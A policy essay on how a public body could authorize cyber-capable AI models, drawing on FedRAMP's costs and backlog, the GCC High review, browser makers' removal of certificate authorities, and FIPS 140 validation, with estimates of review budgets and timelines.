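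The assessment is often one of the shorter steps. Lazarus Alliance's *2026 FedRAMP Assessment* covers 12 assessments completed by the firm, a 3PAO. The median time from kickoff to draft report was 42 business days, or about two months. The sample is small and from one firm, but it suggests that when the whole process takes a year or more, most of that time goes to other steps.

One of those is finding a sponsor. Cloud providers told GAO that this was difficult, and agencies said they lacked the staff and money to sponsor more services. Providers could once seek authorization without an agency sponsor, from a board of chief information officers from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA). But the board chose which applicants to take, and it later stopped work, leaving companies that had already spent money on its process with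 unresolved applications. An authorization body for AI should accept any complete application, so that a developer without connections in government can get a decision.

### What companies and agencies spend

GAO asked 13 cloud providers what their authorizations had cost between 2020 and 2022. Eight gave figures, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.55 million. Three had no data and two did not answer.

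All eight providers included the 3PAO's fee in their reported costs, but four left out their own labor and contractors. One reported about $367,000 for the 3PAO alone. A small business reported $3 million, which also covered its staff, its contractors and changes to its infrastructure. Because these are different companies, the gap between the two figures does not measure the cost of preparation, but a budget that covers only the 3PAO's fee is clearly too small.

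The agencies' figures are even weaker. Five agencies gave estimates for 59 authorizations, nearly all between $69,000 and $400,000, with a few as low as $12,000 and one at $706,000. But 43 of the 59 estimates come from two averages. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported about $380,000 for each of its 27 authorizations, and the Department of Health and Human Services reported about $69,000 for each of 16 of its authorizations. The true costs within each department could have varied a great deal. A sixth agency, the Department of Labor, had not tracked its costs.

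GAO blamed the White House budget office, which had never told agencies which costs to count. As a result, nobody could tell whether FedRAMP was saving money, one of its original goals. According to its log of changes (2026), FedRAMP did not ask for public comment on the reporting of assessment costs until January 2026, just over 14 years after the program began. An AI body could avoid this problem by giving its first applicant a one-page form with separate lines for fees, staff time, computing and product changes.

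### Paperwork and people under Common Criteria

Common Criteria vendors also have to write documents before anyone tests their product. Laboratory officials told GAO in 2006 that this took about six months on average. The evaluation fee was an additional cost, which each vendor negotiated with the laboratory. It depended on the assurance level, the number of functions the vendor included, and the product's design. A product that kept its security functions in a few modules could be cheaper to evaluate because the laboratory might not have to examine the rest.

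Vendors and laboratories also disagreed about how long evaluations took. Vendors counted from the day they decided to seek a certificate until it arrived, while laboratories counted from the signing of the contract to the end of testing, which left out the paperwork and the government's final validation. Any promised timeline therefore needs a stated start and end.

The scheme had too few people for that final validation. It lost about ten validators in fiscal 2005, and training a new one took 12 to 24 months. Meanwhile, the number of products in evaluation rose from about 20 in fiscal 2002 to 142 in February 2006.

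Slow evaluation also affected buyers. Of 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, ten complained that the approved list lacked the latest versions. This is a serious problem for security software, since an old version may lack fixes that the new one has. A slow AI authorization body would likewise leave defenders with an older, approved model while attackers used a newer one from elsewhere.

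### How FedRAMP ended up with a two-year queue

By the fall of 2024, FedRAMP had authorized just over 350 services in 13 years, or about 27 a year. FedRAMP (2025) said it was then "a program operating in crisis," with final authorizations taking more than a year and sometimes almost two. A new applicant that found a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years.

The new managers who wrote that account had some reason to make the program they inherited look bad, but other evidence supports it. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, had complained in 2023 that reviews of new products often took 12 to 18 months. Nearly 90 services were waiting for a final decision, and FedRAMP planned to complete 50 authorizations in the coming year. At that rate, the last service in line would wait about 90/50 = 1.8 years, even if the review of its own documents took only a day.

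In the fiscal year ending September 2025, FedRAMP completed 131 authorizations through its traditional route, Rev5. It also cleared its old backlog and cut the final review to under 30 days. GSA (2025) had already counted 114 authorizations by July, more than double the total for all of the previous year.

The 30 days begin when FedRAMP receives a finished package. They don't include preparation, the 3PAO's assessment or the sponsoring agency's decision, so a company starting from nothing would wait much longer.

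### Automation came after the speedup

In March 2025 FedRAMP also announced 20x, a new route meant to replace much of the paperwork with automated checks. Providers supply machine-readable evidence on a set of "Key Security Indicators" instead of describing their security in long written narratives, as they do under Rev5, so software can do part of the checking and repeat it later.

Automation does not seem to explain why FedRAMP authorizations got faster. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reported GSA's estimate that the wait had fallen from over a year to about five weeks "since the launch of FedRAMP 20x." The drop did follow the launch, but FedRAMP (2025) had already reported a time of 30 days or less in June, when it had authorized 104 products that fiscal year, none of them under 20x. Over the full year, 131 of 144 authorizations (91%) went through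 the traditional route.

Most of the improvement must therefore have had other causes. FedRAMP moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog, which by itself would have shortened the queue. It also made the final review less demanding. Its board decided that the review should ensure agencies had the information to judge a service's risk, and that FedRAMP should stop trying to eliminate all risk itself. In its press kit for the reform, FedRAMP told agencies using the traditional route that they would have to review each package in depth and make their own assessment.

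Whether this made the program less safe depends on what the old review had been catching. Coalfire, which assesses cloud providers, welcomed the change in *RAMPCon 2025 Redefining FedRAMP for the Future* on the grounds that the program office's comments had usually concerned documents rather than security controls. Coalfire benefits when authorization gets easier, but its staff had also read many of those comments. However, a narrower final review is less likely to catch cases where assessors recommend a product they could not fully vet, as two reportedly did with Microsoft's. The agencies that are supposed to look harder told GAO they were short of staff.

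FedRAMP can argue that someone else still makes a decision, since each agency has to authorize its own use of a service. "Certifications," the name FedRAMP gave its authorizations in May 2026, is more accurate for that reason. An AI authorization body would have no second decision to rely on. Once it let a developer sell a model to the public, no agency would review the model again before a criminal used it to attack a hospital. If the body shortened its queue by leaving some decisions to others, those decisions would go back to the developer.

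### Fewer staff, more approvals

FedRAMP achieved its record year while losing most of its people. In its public roadmap, FedRAMP (2025) gives these figures:

| Fiscal year | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $24 million, including $6 million in temporary pandemic funding | Not given |
| 2025 | $22 million at first, cut to $11 million | 80 at the peak in January, 20 in July, 28 at the end of the year |
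| 2026 | About $10 million | Target of 43 |

FedRAMP's budget per authorization was more than $420,000 in fiscal 2024 and about $76,000 in fiscal 2025. The drop overstates the gain in efficiency, because the earlier budget also paid for other work, including a data platform that FedRAMP later thought would probably fail. The approval counts also do not show whether the program, which more than doubled its approvals while losing about two-thirds of its staff, stopped doing necessary or unnecessary work. An AI authorization body could find out by planting flaws and measuring the share missed before and after any such change.

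The cuts did show in the new program. FedRAMP received 26 complete applications for the first 20x pilot in the summer of 2025 but finished reviewing only 13 during that phase, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*. It had not expected so many. Then the federal government shut down for six weeks, and reviewers could not meet the companies. MeriTalk reported that FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, told an industry audience, "We didn't have the staff for it." Too many of the applications were also poor and took up a lot of time. Waterman limited the next pilot to about ten authorizations.

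The public opening of 20x slipped too. FedRAMP had expected it by the end of March 2026. It declared the route "widely available" on June 25, but FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) set August 3 as the first day for entry-level (Class A) applications and August 31 for Classes B and C, which correspond to the old low and moderate levels. FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot Class D, for the most sensitive systems, late in the year.

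*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that by early November FedRAMP had granted seven full Class A certifications and one full Class C certification, which went to the AI company Perplexity. Another 26 services, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, had certifications from the pilots, and nearly 100 products were in process, some of them Anthropic's. Perplexity was certified within about nine weeks of the opening, which is encouraging, but one case is little evidence of how the process will handle nearly 100 more.

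FedRAMP found in the pilots that companies helped speed up automated reviews when they used a consistent data format, defined in advance what would count as a failed check, and put the assessor's comments next to their own results. Assessors also needed more guidance on how to approach the work. All of this would carry over to AI. An assessor could automatically confirm that a model is the version on sale, rerun a benchmark and check that the logs are complete. Searching for a new jailbreak is harder to automate, because the assessor does not know beforehand what to look for. Automated attackers can help, but a body that checked only what was easy to automate would miss the flaws that matter most.

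### What happens while a model waits

METR reported in November 2026 that the time horizon of AI models, on its largely software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. If the trend holds, then after t months the time horizon of the best models will have grown by a factor of

2^(t/3.6)

During a 12-month review, the length of task the best models can handle would grow by a factor of 2^3.33, or about 10. If they could handle a one-day task when the developer applied, they would handle a ten-day task by the time the developer got an answer. During a 30-day review, the factor would be only about 1.2.

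The calculation shows how quickly a verdict would become outdated, although a tenfold longer time horizon does not make a model ten times as dangerous, and hacking skill may grow faster or slower than skill at METR's tasks. After a year, the body would be ruling on a product that few customers still wanted, using tests that newer models might find easy. If it took 12 to 24 months to train its reviewers, as Common Criteria did, time horizons would grow between 10-fold and 100-fold before the reviewers were ready, so it has to hire them long before applications come in.

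Delay also costs the developer money. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing. Over 92 days, that is about $185 million a day. If holding back a model cost the company 1% of its sales, it would lose

0.01 × $17 billion / 92 ≈ $1.85 million a day

Two days of delay would cost as much as the most expensive authorization in GAO's sample. The table extends both calculations, assuming constant sales.

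| Length of review | Growth in time horizon | Sales lost, at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2-fold | $55 million |
| 42 business days | 1.5-fold | $109 million |
| 12 months | 10-fold | $674 million |
| 24 months | 100-fold | $1.35 billion |

The 1% is a guess. It could be far too low if customers left for a competitor whose model was already approved, or too high if they kept paying for the older model and upgraded later. Lost sales also exceed lost profit, because the company saves the cost of running the model. But even at a tenth of the assumed rate, a 30-day review would cost $5.5 million, more than any of the cloud providers reported spending.

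For a company of this size, the assessment fee matters far less than the time the assessment takes. Each extra day of testing costs the developer nearly $2 million, so it would gladly pay $2 million for a second team of assessors that saved three days. That daily cost would also put assessors under heavy pressure to finish quickly, so an assessor that needs another week should not have to request it from someone who controls its next contract.

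### Small and open-weight developers

The cloud providers spent $1.55 million on average, an amount Anthropic took in about every 12 minutes. For a startup with $10 million in annual sales, it is 15% of the year's revenue. Delay is a smaller concern than the fee if the startup already has other products to sell. If the delay costs it 1% of sales, it loses $274 a day, so waiting three months to save half the fee would be worthwhile. A startup whose only product is the model under review is worse off, because it has no sales until the body decides and still has to pay its staff.

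A flat fee would favor the largest developers. The body could instead charge in proportion to revenue, so large developers would cover most of the cost. The depth of the assessment should not vary with the fee, because criminals could misuse a model from a developer of any size.

A developer that publishes its weights may earn nothing from the model directly. Its assessment would be cheaper, because safeguards that anyone can remove would not count and would not need testing. But if the model fails because it is too capable, the developer may be unable to fix it and has already paid for the training, whereas a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can add safeguards and apply again. A cheap test on a partly trained version would give the open-weight developer a warning while it could still change its plans.

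Many small companies would not need their own assessment. A company that builds a product on an approved model without changing the model's safeguards could rely on the original approval, much as federal agencies reused existing FedRAMP authorizations 350 times in fiscal 2025.

### A trial budget

If four developers each submitted a model every 23 days, the interval between OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber, the authorization body would receive about 63 applications a year. This is probably an overestimate of the full reviews needed, since rules for minor changes could exempt some applications, but it is useful for testing whether the body could handle the workload.

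The 1,000-hour search for a universal jailbreak in the example standard would take 25 person-weeks. A guess for the rest of the assessment is 27 person-weeks, about as long as METR's study of Anthropic's research took. One assessment would then take about 52 person-weeks, or 12 people working for 30 days.

On average, 4 × 30/23 = 5.2 applications would be under review at once. Six teams would not always be enough, because applications do not arrive evenly. If they came at random, more than six would be in progress about a quarter of the time, and developers would start to queue. With eight teams, a queue would form only about 8% of the time.

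| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | 8 teams of 12, at $500,000 a person with overhead | $48 million |
| Computing | 63 assessments and 16 blind repeats, at $500,000 each | $40 million |
| The body's own staff | 28 people, as at FedRAMP in late 2025, at the same rate | $14 million |
| Total | | $102 million |

The computing budget would buy ten billion output tokens per assessment at Claude Fable 5's list price of $50 per million. A developer could supply the tokens more cheaply, but it could then also ration them.

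The total is about four times FedRAMP's largest recent budget, but only 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter sales, and four developers would split it. Finding the 96 assessors would be harder than raising the money, since that is almost three times METR's entire staff.

On an average day, almost three of the eight teams would have no new application to work on. A budget office would count this as $17 million a year in idle staff, which is about what one large developer would lose in nine days of delay. The spare teams could carry out the blind repeats in quiet weeks. Without spare teams, the body would have to make developers wait or test less whenever several models arrived together.

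The body's funding also has to be steady. FedRAMP lost half its budget in the middle of a year, and its reviews stalled when the government shut down. A delay as long as that shutdown would cost a developer like Anthropic about $80 million at the 1% rate, and developers would soon complain to Congress. A fixed annual levy on developers, with several months' spending in reserve, would protect the body better than yearly appropriations. It would also be better than a fee for each application, which would give the body a reason to encourage more applications.

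### Thirty days for a model

The body could complete a review in 30 days only by doing much of the work beforehand. One possible schedule is as follows:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the application | The body settles the tools, the computing budget and secure access. Assessors practice on an earlier version of the model. |
| Days 1–3 | Assessors confirm that they have the version the developer will sell, and start the capability test. |
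| Days 4–21 | Skilled testers attack the safeguards and stage misuse to test the monitoring. |
| Days 22–26 | The developer responds and fixes what it can, and the assessors test the fixes. |
| Days 27–30 | The body decides. |

The steps can take longer for some models than for others. The UK AI Security Institute's ten runs on a simulated network were enough to show that Claude Mythos Preview was dangerous to poorly protected systems. A short test like this can justify holding a model back while the assessors examine its safeguards, but a model that fails at the first few attacks needs more testing before they can clear it.

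Some of the 30 days could overlap with work the developer does anyway. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public announcement. A 30-day review that began when staff got the model would have ended 12 days before the announcement. The assessors would have had to repeat some tests on the final version, but the review might have delayed the launch by a few days or not at all.

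The clock should stop while the developer prepares an answer or a major fix, since otherwise a slow applicant could use up the body's review time. It should keep running when the body is short of staff. If the body then missed its deadline, it could refund the fee and publicly explain the delay. Automatic approval would be a bad remedy, because anyone who wanted weaker review could get it by cutting the body's budget. The body should also publish the total time from a developer's first contact to the final decision, alongside the time counted toward the 30-day target, so that it cannot meet the target by making developers wait to apply.

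## Being able to refuse an applicant

A deadline is of little use if the body cannot refuse an applicant. FedRAMP spent nearly five years reviewing a Microsoft product called GCC High and then approved it, although its own reviewers lacked confidence in the product's security. ProPublica reported the case in March 2026, drawing on internal memos, emails, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

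### The GCC High review

GCC High is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data, with email, Teams and many other services. The Justice Department authorized it for its own use in early 2020 and soon deployed it. In April the application reached FedRAMP for the final program review.

FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams showing how data traveled between servers and where Microsoft encrypted it. Microsoft said this was too hard for every service, so the reviewers asked it to start with its email service, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where encryption and decryption took place. FedRAMP supplied a template, but Microsoft's diagrams never had the detail the reviewers wanted, and the review never got past Exchange. Members of the FedRAMP team said that Amazon and Google routinely provided such detail.

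Microsoft blames FedRAMP for the delay. Its liaison, John Bergin, called the requests a "rock fetching exercise" and said no standard existed for the drawings. The company says it provided comprehensive documentation and found other ways to share the information.

The 3PAOs that Microsoft hired, first Coalfire and then Kratos, also had doubts. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both said privately in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information for a proper assessment from Microsoft. Coalfire did not respond to ProPublica's questions. Kratos stands by its recommendation of GCC High and denies that it would ever sign off on a product it could not fully vet. FedRAMP thought Kratos should push Microsoft harder, and it put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in the loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some assessors more training.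 Microsoft says it knew of no private warnings. GSA did not answer questions about them, but said that an assessor should report such problems in a formal finding so that the provider can fix them.

In the summer of 2023, Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft cloud that FedRAMP had authorized, and stole emails from senior officials. After a call from the White House, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, understood that the White House would support him if he stood firm. In October he ended the GCC High review and told Microsoft it would have to start over. His staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions, and they still did not have the diagrams. Those hours average about 11 a month over three and a half years, so the review must have been mostly waiting.

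Microsoft looked for allies instead. A Justice Department official said that Bergin had urged the department to "throw around our weight." At a meeting that December, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept what the assessor and the Justice Department had already found. The department's chief information officer backed him and criticized FedRAMP's work. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says her hiring was unrelated to the decisions on GCC High.

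Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The team finished reviewing only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. In its summary, the team reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture." On December 26, 2024, FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, with conditions for continued oversight and a report warning agencies of unknown risks.

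Microsoft says that FedRAMP never sent it the team's criticisms, and that it has since met the conditions. GSA did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High, but said that FedRAMP's role is not to determine whether a cloud service is secure enough.

### What decided the outcome

FedRAMP had heard the private warnings in the first year and its own reviewers had found the same gaps, so assessor capture did not decide this case. The assessors' reports mainly gave Microsoft an argument. Bergin said that because FedRAMP approves the assessors, it should have raised any complaint about their answers with them.

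Missing information does not explain the approval either. In October 2023, FedRAMP ended the review because it lacked the diagrams. Fourteen months later it approved the product, although it still had not examined most of it and had found serious problems in the part it had examined.

The team's summary gave a different reason: "Not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H." FedRAMP had let agencies use the product during the review, and its use had spread from the Justice Department to other agencies and to defense contractors such as Boeing. The Pentagon requires its contractors' cloud products to meet FedRAMP's standards, so some contractors worried that they were out of compliance and could lose their contracts.

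Delay favors the applicant. Suppose an agency can expect a risky product to cost it $10 million in breaches, and the product is worth $4 million more to the agency than the next best one. Before the agency adopts the product, a refusal saves it $10 million and costs it $4 million. Three years later, the agency has moved its files and trained its staff, and switching would cost another $8 million. A refusal now costs $12 million, so the reviewer should approve a product that it should have refused three years earlier, on the same evidence of danger. The calculation is the same for fifty agencies as for one, but fifty can put much more pressure on the reviewer.

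Dependence was only one of the causes. Conrad ended the review even though the Justice Department had used GCC High for more than three years. His decision was easier because it did not force any agency to stop using the product. ProPublica also reported that FedRAMP gave in partly because it lacked the resources to keep going. The missing diagrams contributed indirectly, because dependence grew during the years spent arguing over them. FedRAMP could have refused much more easily in 2020, when the Justice Department was only beginning to deploy the product.

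### Browser makers that removed large companies

Web browser makers have turned away companies that many people depended on. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks the site's certificate, a small file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. Each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities it accepts. If it removes one, people who visit a site with that authority's certificate see a full-page warning, and the authority loses most of its business.

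In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and issued certificates for Google's domains and more than 20 others. A false certificate lets an attacker pose as the real site and read what people send to it. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, estimated that attackers could intercept the communications of 300,000 Iranians. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gave three reasons for permanently removing the company from Firefox: DigiNotar had found some of the false certificates six weeks earlier without telling Mozilla, nobody could establish how many there were, and attackers were already using them.

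The Dutch government depended on DigiNotar, and DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011) reported that most government websites nearly went offline. According to CIO, a minister warned that withdrawing DigiNotar's certificates immediately could block automatic communication between computers. Mozilla at first exempted certificates from the government's own program from its block, because Dutch officials believed the hackers had not reached them. It dropped the exemption within days, after the government audited DigiNotar and changed its mind. Microsoft delayed its block in the Netherlands by one week at the government's request, according to Forstrom's *More on Microsoft’s response to the DigiNotar compromise* (2011).

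DigiNotar was a small company. Comodo, a much larger authority, had also issued false certificates after an attack that year, but browser makers continued to trust it. In *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)*, Szalachowski, Chuat and Perrig (2016) described authorities like Comodo as "too big to be revoked," because removing one would cut users off from a large part of the web. Mozilla said it kept Comodo because the company had reported the attack immediately and contained it. Both reasons may have mattered, and we cannot tell from this one case which mattered more.

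Symantec was a better test, since in early 2015 it accounted for more than 30% of all valid certificates. In March 2017, Google published its case against the company, which had let at least four other organizations issue certificates through its systems without proper oversight. As Google asked more questions, the known number of improperly issued certificates grew from 127 to at least 30,000. Google thought removing Symantec immediately would break too many websites, so it proposed to phase the company out. Website owners objected to being punished for Symantec's mistakes, and one called them "innocent bystanders."

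After months of public debate, Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a final schedule. Chrome first stopped accepting certificates that Symantec's old system issued after December 1, 2017. It then rejected those from before June 2016, which were the riskiest, and finally, from October 2018, all the rest. Symantec had meanwhile sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, which offered free replacements, but many website owners still waited. In July 2018, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use*, 3.5% of the top million websites still had certificates that were about to stop working. Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* postponed the last step in Firefox by one version, when the share was still above 1%.

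Google and Mozilla withdrew their trust in Entrust as a certificate authority in 2024, although there had been no break-in. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and unmet promises, and applied the rule that an authority's value to Chrome users must exceed the risk of including it. Mozilla had given Entrust until June 7 to produce a credible plan with measurable goals. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, found the new commitments not meaningfully different from those Entrust had made in 2020 and broken. Entrust said it was disappointed and would continue with its improvements.

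### Why phased removal worked

Chrome rejects only Entrust certificates issued after November 11, 2024, and Firefox only those issued after November 30. A certificate lasts at most 398 days. In *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, Ayer (2024) calculated that the older certificates would all expire by January 2, 2026, and that Mozilla could then delete Entrust from its list without breaking any websites. Website owners had to renew their certificates anyway, so they only had to buy the next one elsewhere. In terms of the earlier example, the $8 million switching cost fell almost to zero.

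A cutoff date suits an authority that is unreliable but not immediately dangerous. Ayer notes that a dishonest authority could get around Firefox's cutoff by backdating new certificates. Chrome makes this harder by using timestamps from public logs, much as Szalachowski and colleagues had suggested. Neither approach would have been safe with DigiNotar, because its attackers already held working certificates and its records were too poor to tell the false certificates from the real ones.

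FedRAMP could not refuse GCC High as easily. Certificate users can buy an equivalent from many other authorities, but an agency cannot replace its email, documents and meetings so simply. GCC High also had no expiry date that would have required its users to choose again anyway.

Browser makers could also enforce their decisions. A change to Chrome's list reaches people's computers with a software update, whereas agencies could keep using GCC High after FedRAMP had ended its review. But the browser makers' control was incomplete. *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* (2020) found that Entrust had vouched for DigiNotar in 2007, so some software could still accept DigiNotar's certificates through Entrust for up to two years after DigiNotar's removal.

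It also helped that Google and Mozilla posted their evidence publicly, where customers, competitors and the accused company could respond to it. FedRAMP kept its doubts mostly private while Microsoft marketed GCC High as meeting the program's requirements.

Browser makers have an advantage that a public body would lack, because users who disagree with their decisions can choose another browser. Daniel Veditz made this point on Mozilla's behalf when a reader accused it of acting as judge, jury and executioner, and he added that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Firefox. A developer that needs a public body's permission to sell its model cannot choose another body, so it should be able to appeal.

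### Keeping refusal possible for AI models

An authorization body should bar general release until it has decided. During the review, it could still let a few defenders use the model under contracts that set an end date and warn that access may not continue. The end date matters more than keeping the group small, because access then stops unless the body extends it. Without an end date, the body would have to take a useful tool away from companies as powerful as Apple and Microsoft, which would be hard even if only a few had access.

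Low prices can also create dependence early. ProPublica found that a free security upgrade from Microsoft effectively locked federal customers in, because leaving after the trial would have been cumbersome and costly. Last year, agencies could get OpenAI's ChatGPT for $1 and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. Customers can probably replace an AI model more easily than an office suite, but switching gets harder once they have built their own software around it. The body should therefore count free trials and discounted pilots as use.

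Many cyber-capable models will already be on sale when such a body opens. For these it could use the Entrust method, closing the model to new customers and giving existing ones a fixed time to switch. This would suit a developer that has been slow to supply evidence. If criminals are already using the model, it should be withdrawn immediately from every channel, including the cloud platforms that resell it, because existing customers can do as much harm with it as new ones. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the body has to refuse before release, because published copies can't be recalled.

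The body must also decide in advance what happens when time runs out. The 30-day schedule above doesn't count the time a developer spends preparing an answer, so those pauses need a limit, or a review could drag on as GCC High's did. The periods in this table are only suggestions.

| Situation | Default outcome |
|---|---|
| The developer has not supplied the required evidence after 60 days of pauses | The application fails, and the developer may submit a new one |
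| The assessors have found a serious danger that the developer has not fixed | The body refuses the application |
| The evidence is complete, but the body has missed its deadline | The model stays unreleased; the body refunds the fee, explains the delay and sets a new date within two weeks |
| One known gap remains, and the developer has a tested way to close it | The body approves the model for 90 days, with a cap on the number of users |

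Mozilla used a default of this kind in the Symantec dispute. Gerv (2017) announced on Mozilla's public forum that Google's final proposal would apply unless Mozilla made and communicated a different decision. A default refusal is fair only if the developer knows from the start what evidence it must provide. Bergin's complaint that FedRAMP had no standard for its diagrams would be a good defense if it were true. An authorization body can rule out that defense by publishing examples of acceptable evidence before it takes applications.

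Conditional approval is reasonable when everyone knows what is missing. For example, if a developer needs a few more weeks to extend its monitoring to one cloud platform, the body could approve the model on every other channel in the meantime. The body should not grant conditional approval when assessors could not examine a danger, as FedRAMP did with most of GCC High.

A conditional approval should also expire automatically. To withdraw GCC High's authorization, FedRAMP would have had to act against its own users, and it lost much of its staff within months of granting the authorization. With an expiry date, the approval lapses unless the developer shows that it has met the condition. Google (2018) also set an expiry date in the Symantec removal, letting companies switch off the block on their own computers, but only until January 1, 2019. The cap on users is also necessary, because without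 it the model could spread so widely in 90 days that the body would be no freer to refuse it than before.

Finally, the body should publish the reasons for every decision, leaving out details that would help attackers. FedRAMP warned agencies in its report on GCC High, but the public learned of the reviewers' lack of confidence only from ProPublica, more than a year later. An official who wants to approve a model against the assessors' advice should have to explain why under their own name. The body should also publish a record of every contact from companies and government departments about a pending application, since a department with good reasons for wanting a product approved can give them in public.

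### The cost of a wrong refusal

When the authorization body refuses a model, defenders lose access to it too. According to an internal slide described in *Renee Dudley's Techdirt Profile*, Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's widely used collaboration software, in April 2026 alone. If a body had kept the model from everyone that month, attackers with a similar model might have found those bugs first. A short delay would have done less harm than the bug count suggests, since older models might have found some of the same bugs and Microsoft's engineers could not patch them as fast as Mythos Preview found them.

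Whether a refusal does more good than harm depends on how often the assessment is right. Let f be the share of failed models that really are inadequate, H the harm from approving an inadequate model, and D the loss to defenders from refusing an adequate one. Refusing a model that has failed is worthwhile, on average, when

f × H > (1 − f) × D

The weak assessment described earlier passed 90% of inadequate models, and only 36% of the models it failed were inadequate. At f = 0.36, refusal is justified only if a wrong approval is at least 1.8 times as harmful as a wrong refusal. Of the models that failed the stricter assessment, 80% were inadequate, so refusal would be justified even if a wrong approval did only a quarter as much harm as a wrong refusal. A body therefore needs to fund good assessments before it can confidently refuse models.

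The body can also make D smaller by refusing a general release but allowing a restricted one, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Vetted defenders would keep the tool, and the loss would fall on those outside the program, such as small hospitals and volunteer software projects. If the refusal was a mistake, the developer could apply again with better evidence, but nobody could undo a mistaken approval once the weights were published.

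Barring use of a model before the body decides removes the pressure that got GCC High approved, but it could make the body too cautious. Website owners protested against Symantec's removal because they knew what they stood to lose. A hospital that has never used a model does not know which flaws it would have found, so the developer may be the only one to object, and the body will have reason to discount the developer's claims. To get better evidence, the body could require defenders with trial access to report the flaws they find and how many of them an older model also finds. It should then include an estimate of the loss to defenders in its published reasons for each refusal.

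## Keeping an authorization valid as the model changes

Once the body has approved a model with a particular set of safeguards, the developer will want to change the model or the safeguards, perhaps within days. Developers also connect models to new tools and admit more users. Even an unchanged model becomes riskier when someone publishes a new way around its safeguards. Requiring a fresh approval for every change would delay fixes for known flaws, but without any new approvals the authorization would soon apply to a product that was no longer sold.

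### Re-evaluate, notify or wait

Under Common Criteria, as GAO described it in 2006, a vendor with a new version of a product can have the whole product evaluated again or ask for validation of the changes alone. To have only the changes validated, the vendor must join an assurance maintenance program and submit a plan for maintaining the product.

The narrower review makes sense when a change doesn't affect the rest of the product, such as a new menu on a firewall that filters traffic as before. Some AI safeguards can be separated in this way, such as a classifier that sits outside the model and screens requests. But further training changes the model's weights, which can alter any of its behavior, so no one can be certain that any particular part stayed the same.

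FedRAMP used to require agency officials to review and approve most significant changes to a cloud service. The Business Software Alliance complained in 2023 that a change request often took 4 to 12 months. Its members wanted less review, but FedRAMP later agreed that a few overburdened agency security teams were holding up new features across the government. The White House budget office had by then told FedRAMP to let providers deploy changes "at their own pace." FedRAMP (2026) opened a notification process to its traditional providers in February and hoped most would adopt it by the end of the year. The process becomes compulsory in 2027.

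FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes as follows:

| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches, extra server capacity | Nothing |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an AI service that already has approval | Notify within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that trains on federal customer data | Notify 30 and again 10 business days before starting, and again afterwards |
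| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service to a class for more sensitive data | Get a new assessment |

In an emergency, the provider can act first and file the notices later. FedRAMP can require advance approval only as a condition of a corrective action plan or another agreement. The provider classifies its own changes and keeps records that FedRAMP can ask to see.

Notification works for FedRAMP because the people at risk are the customers, and an agency that dislikes a change can stop using the service. A hospital that criminals attack with an AI model is usually not the developer's customer and can't decline the update. FedRAMP's categories would also fit badly, as the table's second row shows. Adding a model hardly matters to an agency whose data stays where it was, so a notice two weeks later is enough, but the new model could be the most dangerous change an authorization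 body has to consider.

### Validated or patched

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and handles the keys. Federal agencies must use modules that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has validated, and they must also patch known flaws. When someone finds a flaw in a validated module, the repaired version has no validation yet, so an agency using the module can't obey both rules.

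FedRAMP (2025) generally prefers the patched version. It reasons that a known flaw can create more risk than validation removes, especially if the module had passed validation before the patch. It allows exceptions, such as when other defenses already block the flaw. Cloud providers that use the patched version must show that each major new version goes to NIST's validation program within six months of release.

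The conflict would matter less if validation were quick. In CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026), program manager David Hawes reported that the last 30 validations took an average of 348 days. He said that NIST had cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months despite losing staff. NIST wants to get validation down to "days."

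In July 2026, 285 modules were in active review and 234 were in laboratory testing, according to FedRAMP (2026). NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 181 entries on November 30. If the 285 and 181 figures are comparable, the queue has shrunk by about a third. Google had four entries for one module, BoringCrypto, presumably because newer versions had joined the queue before NIST finished with the older ones.

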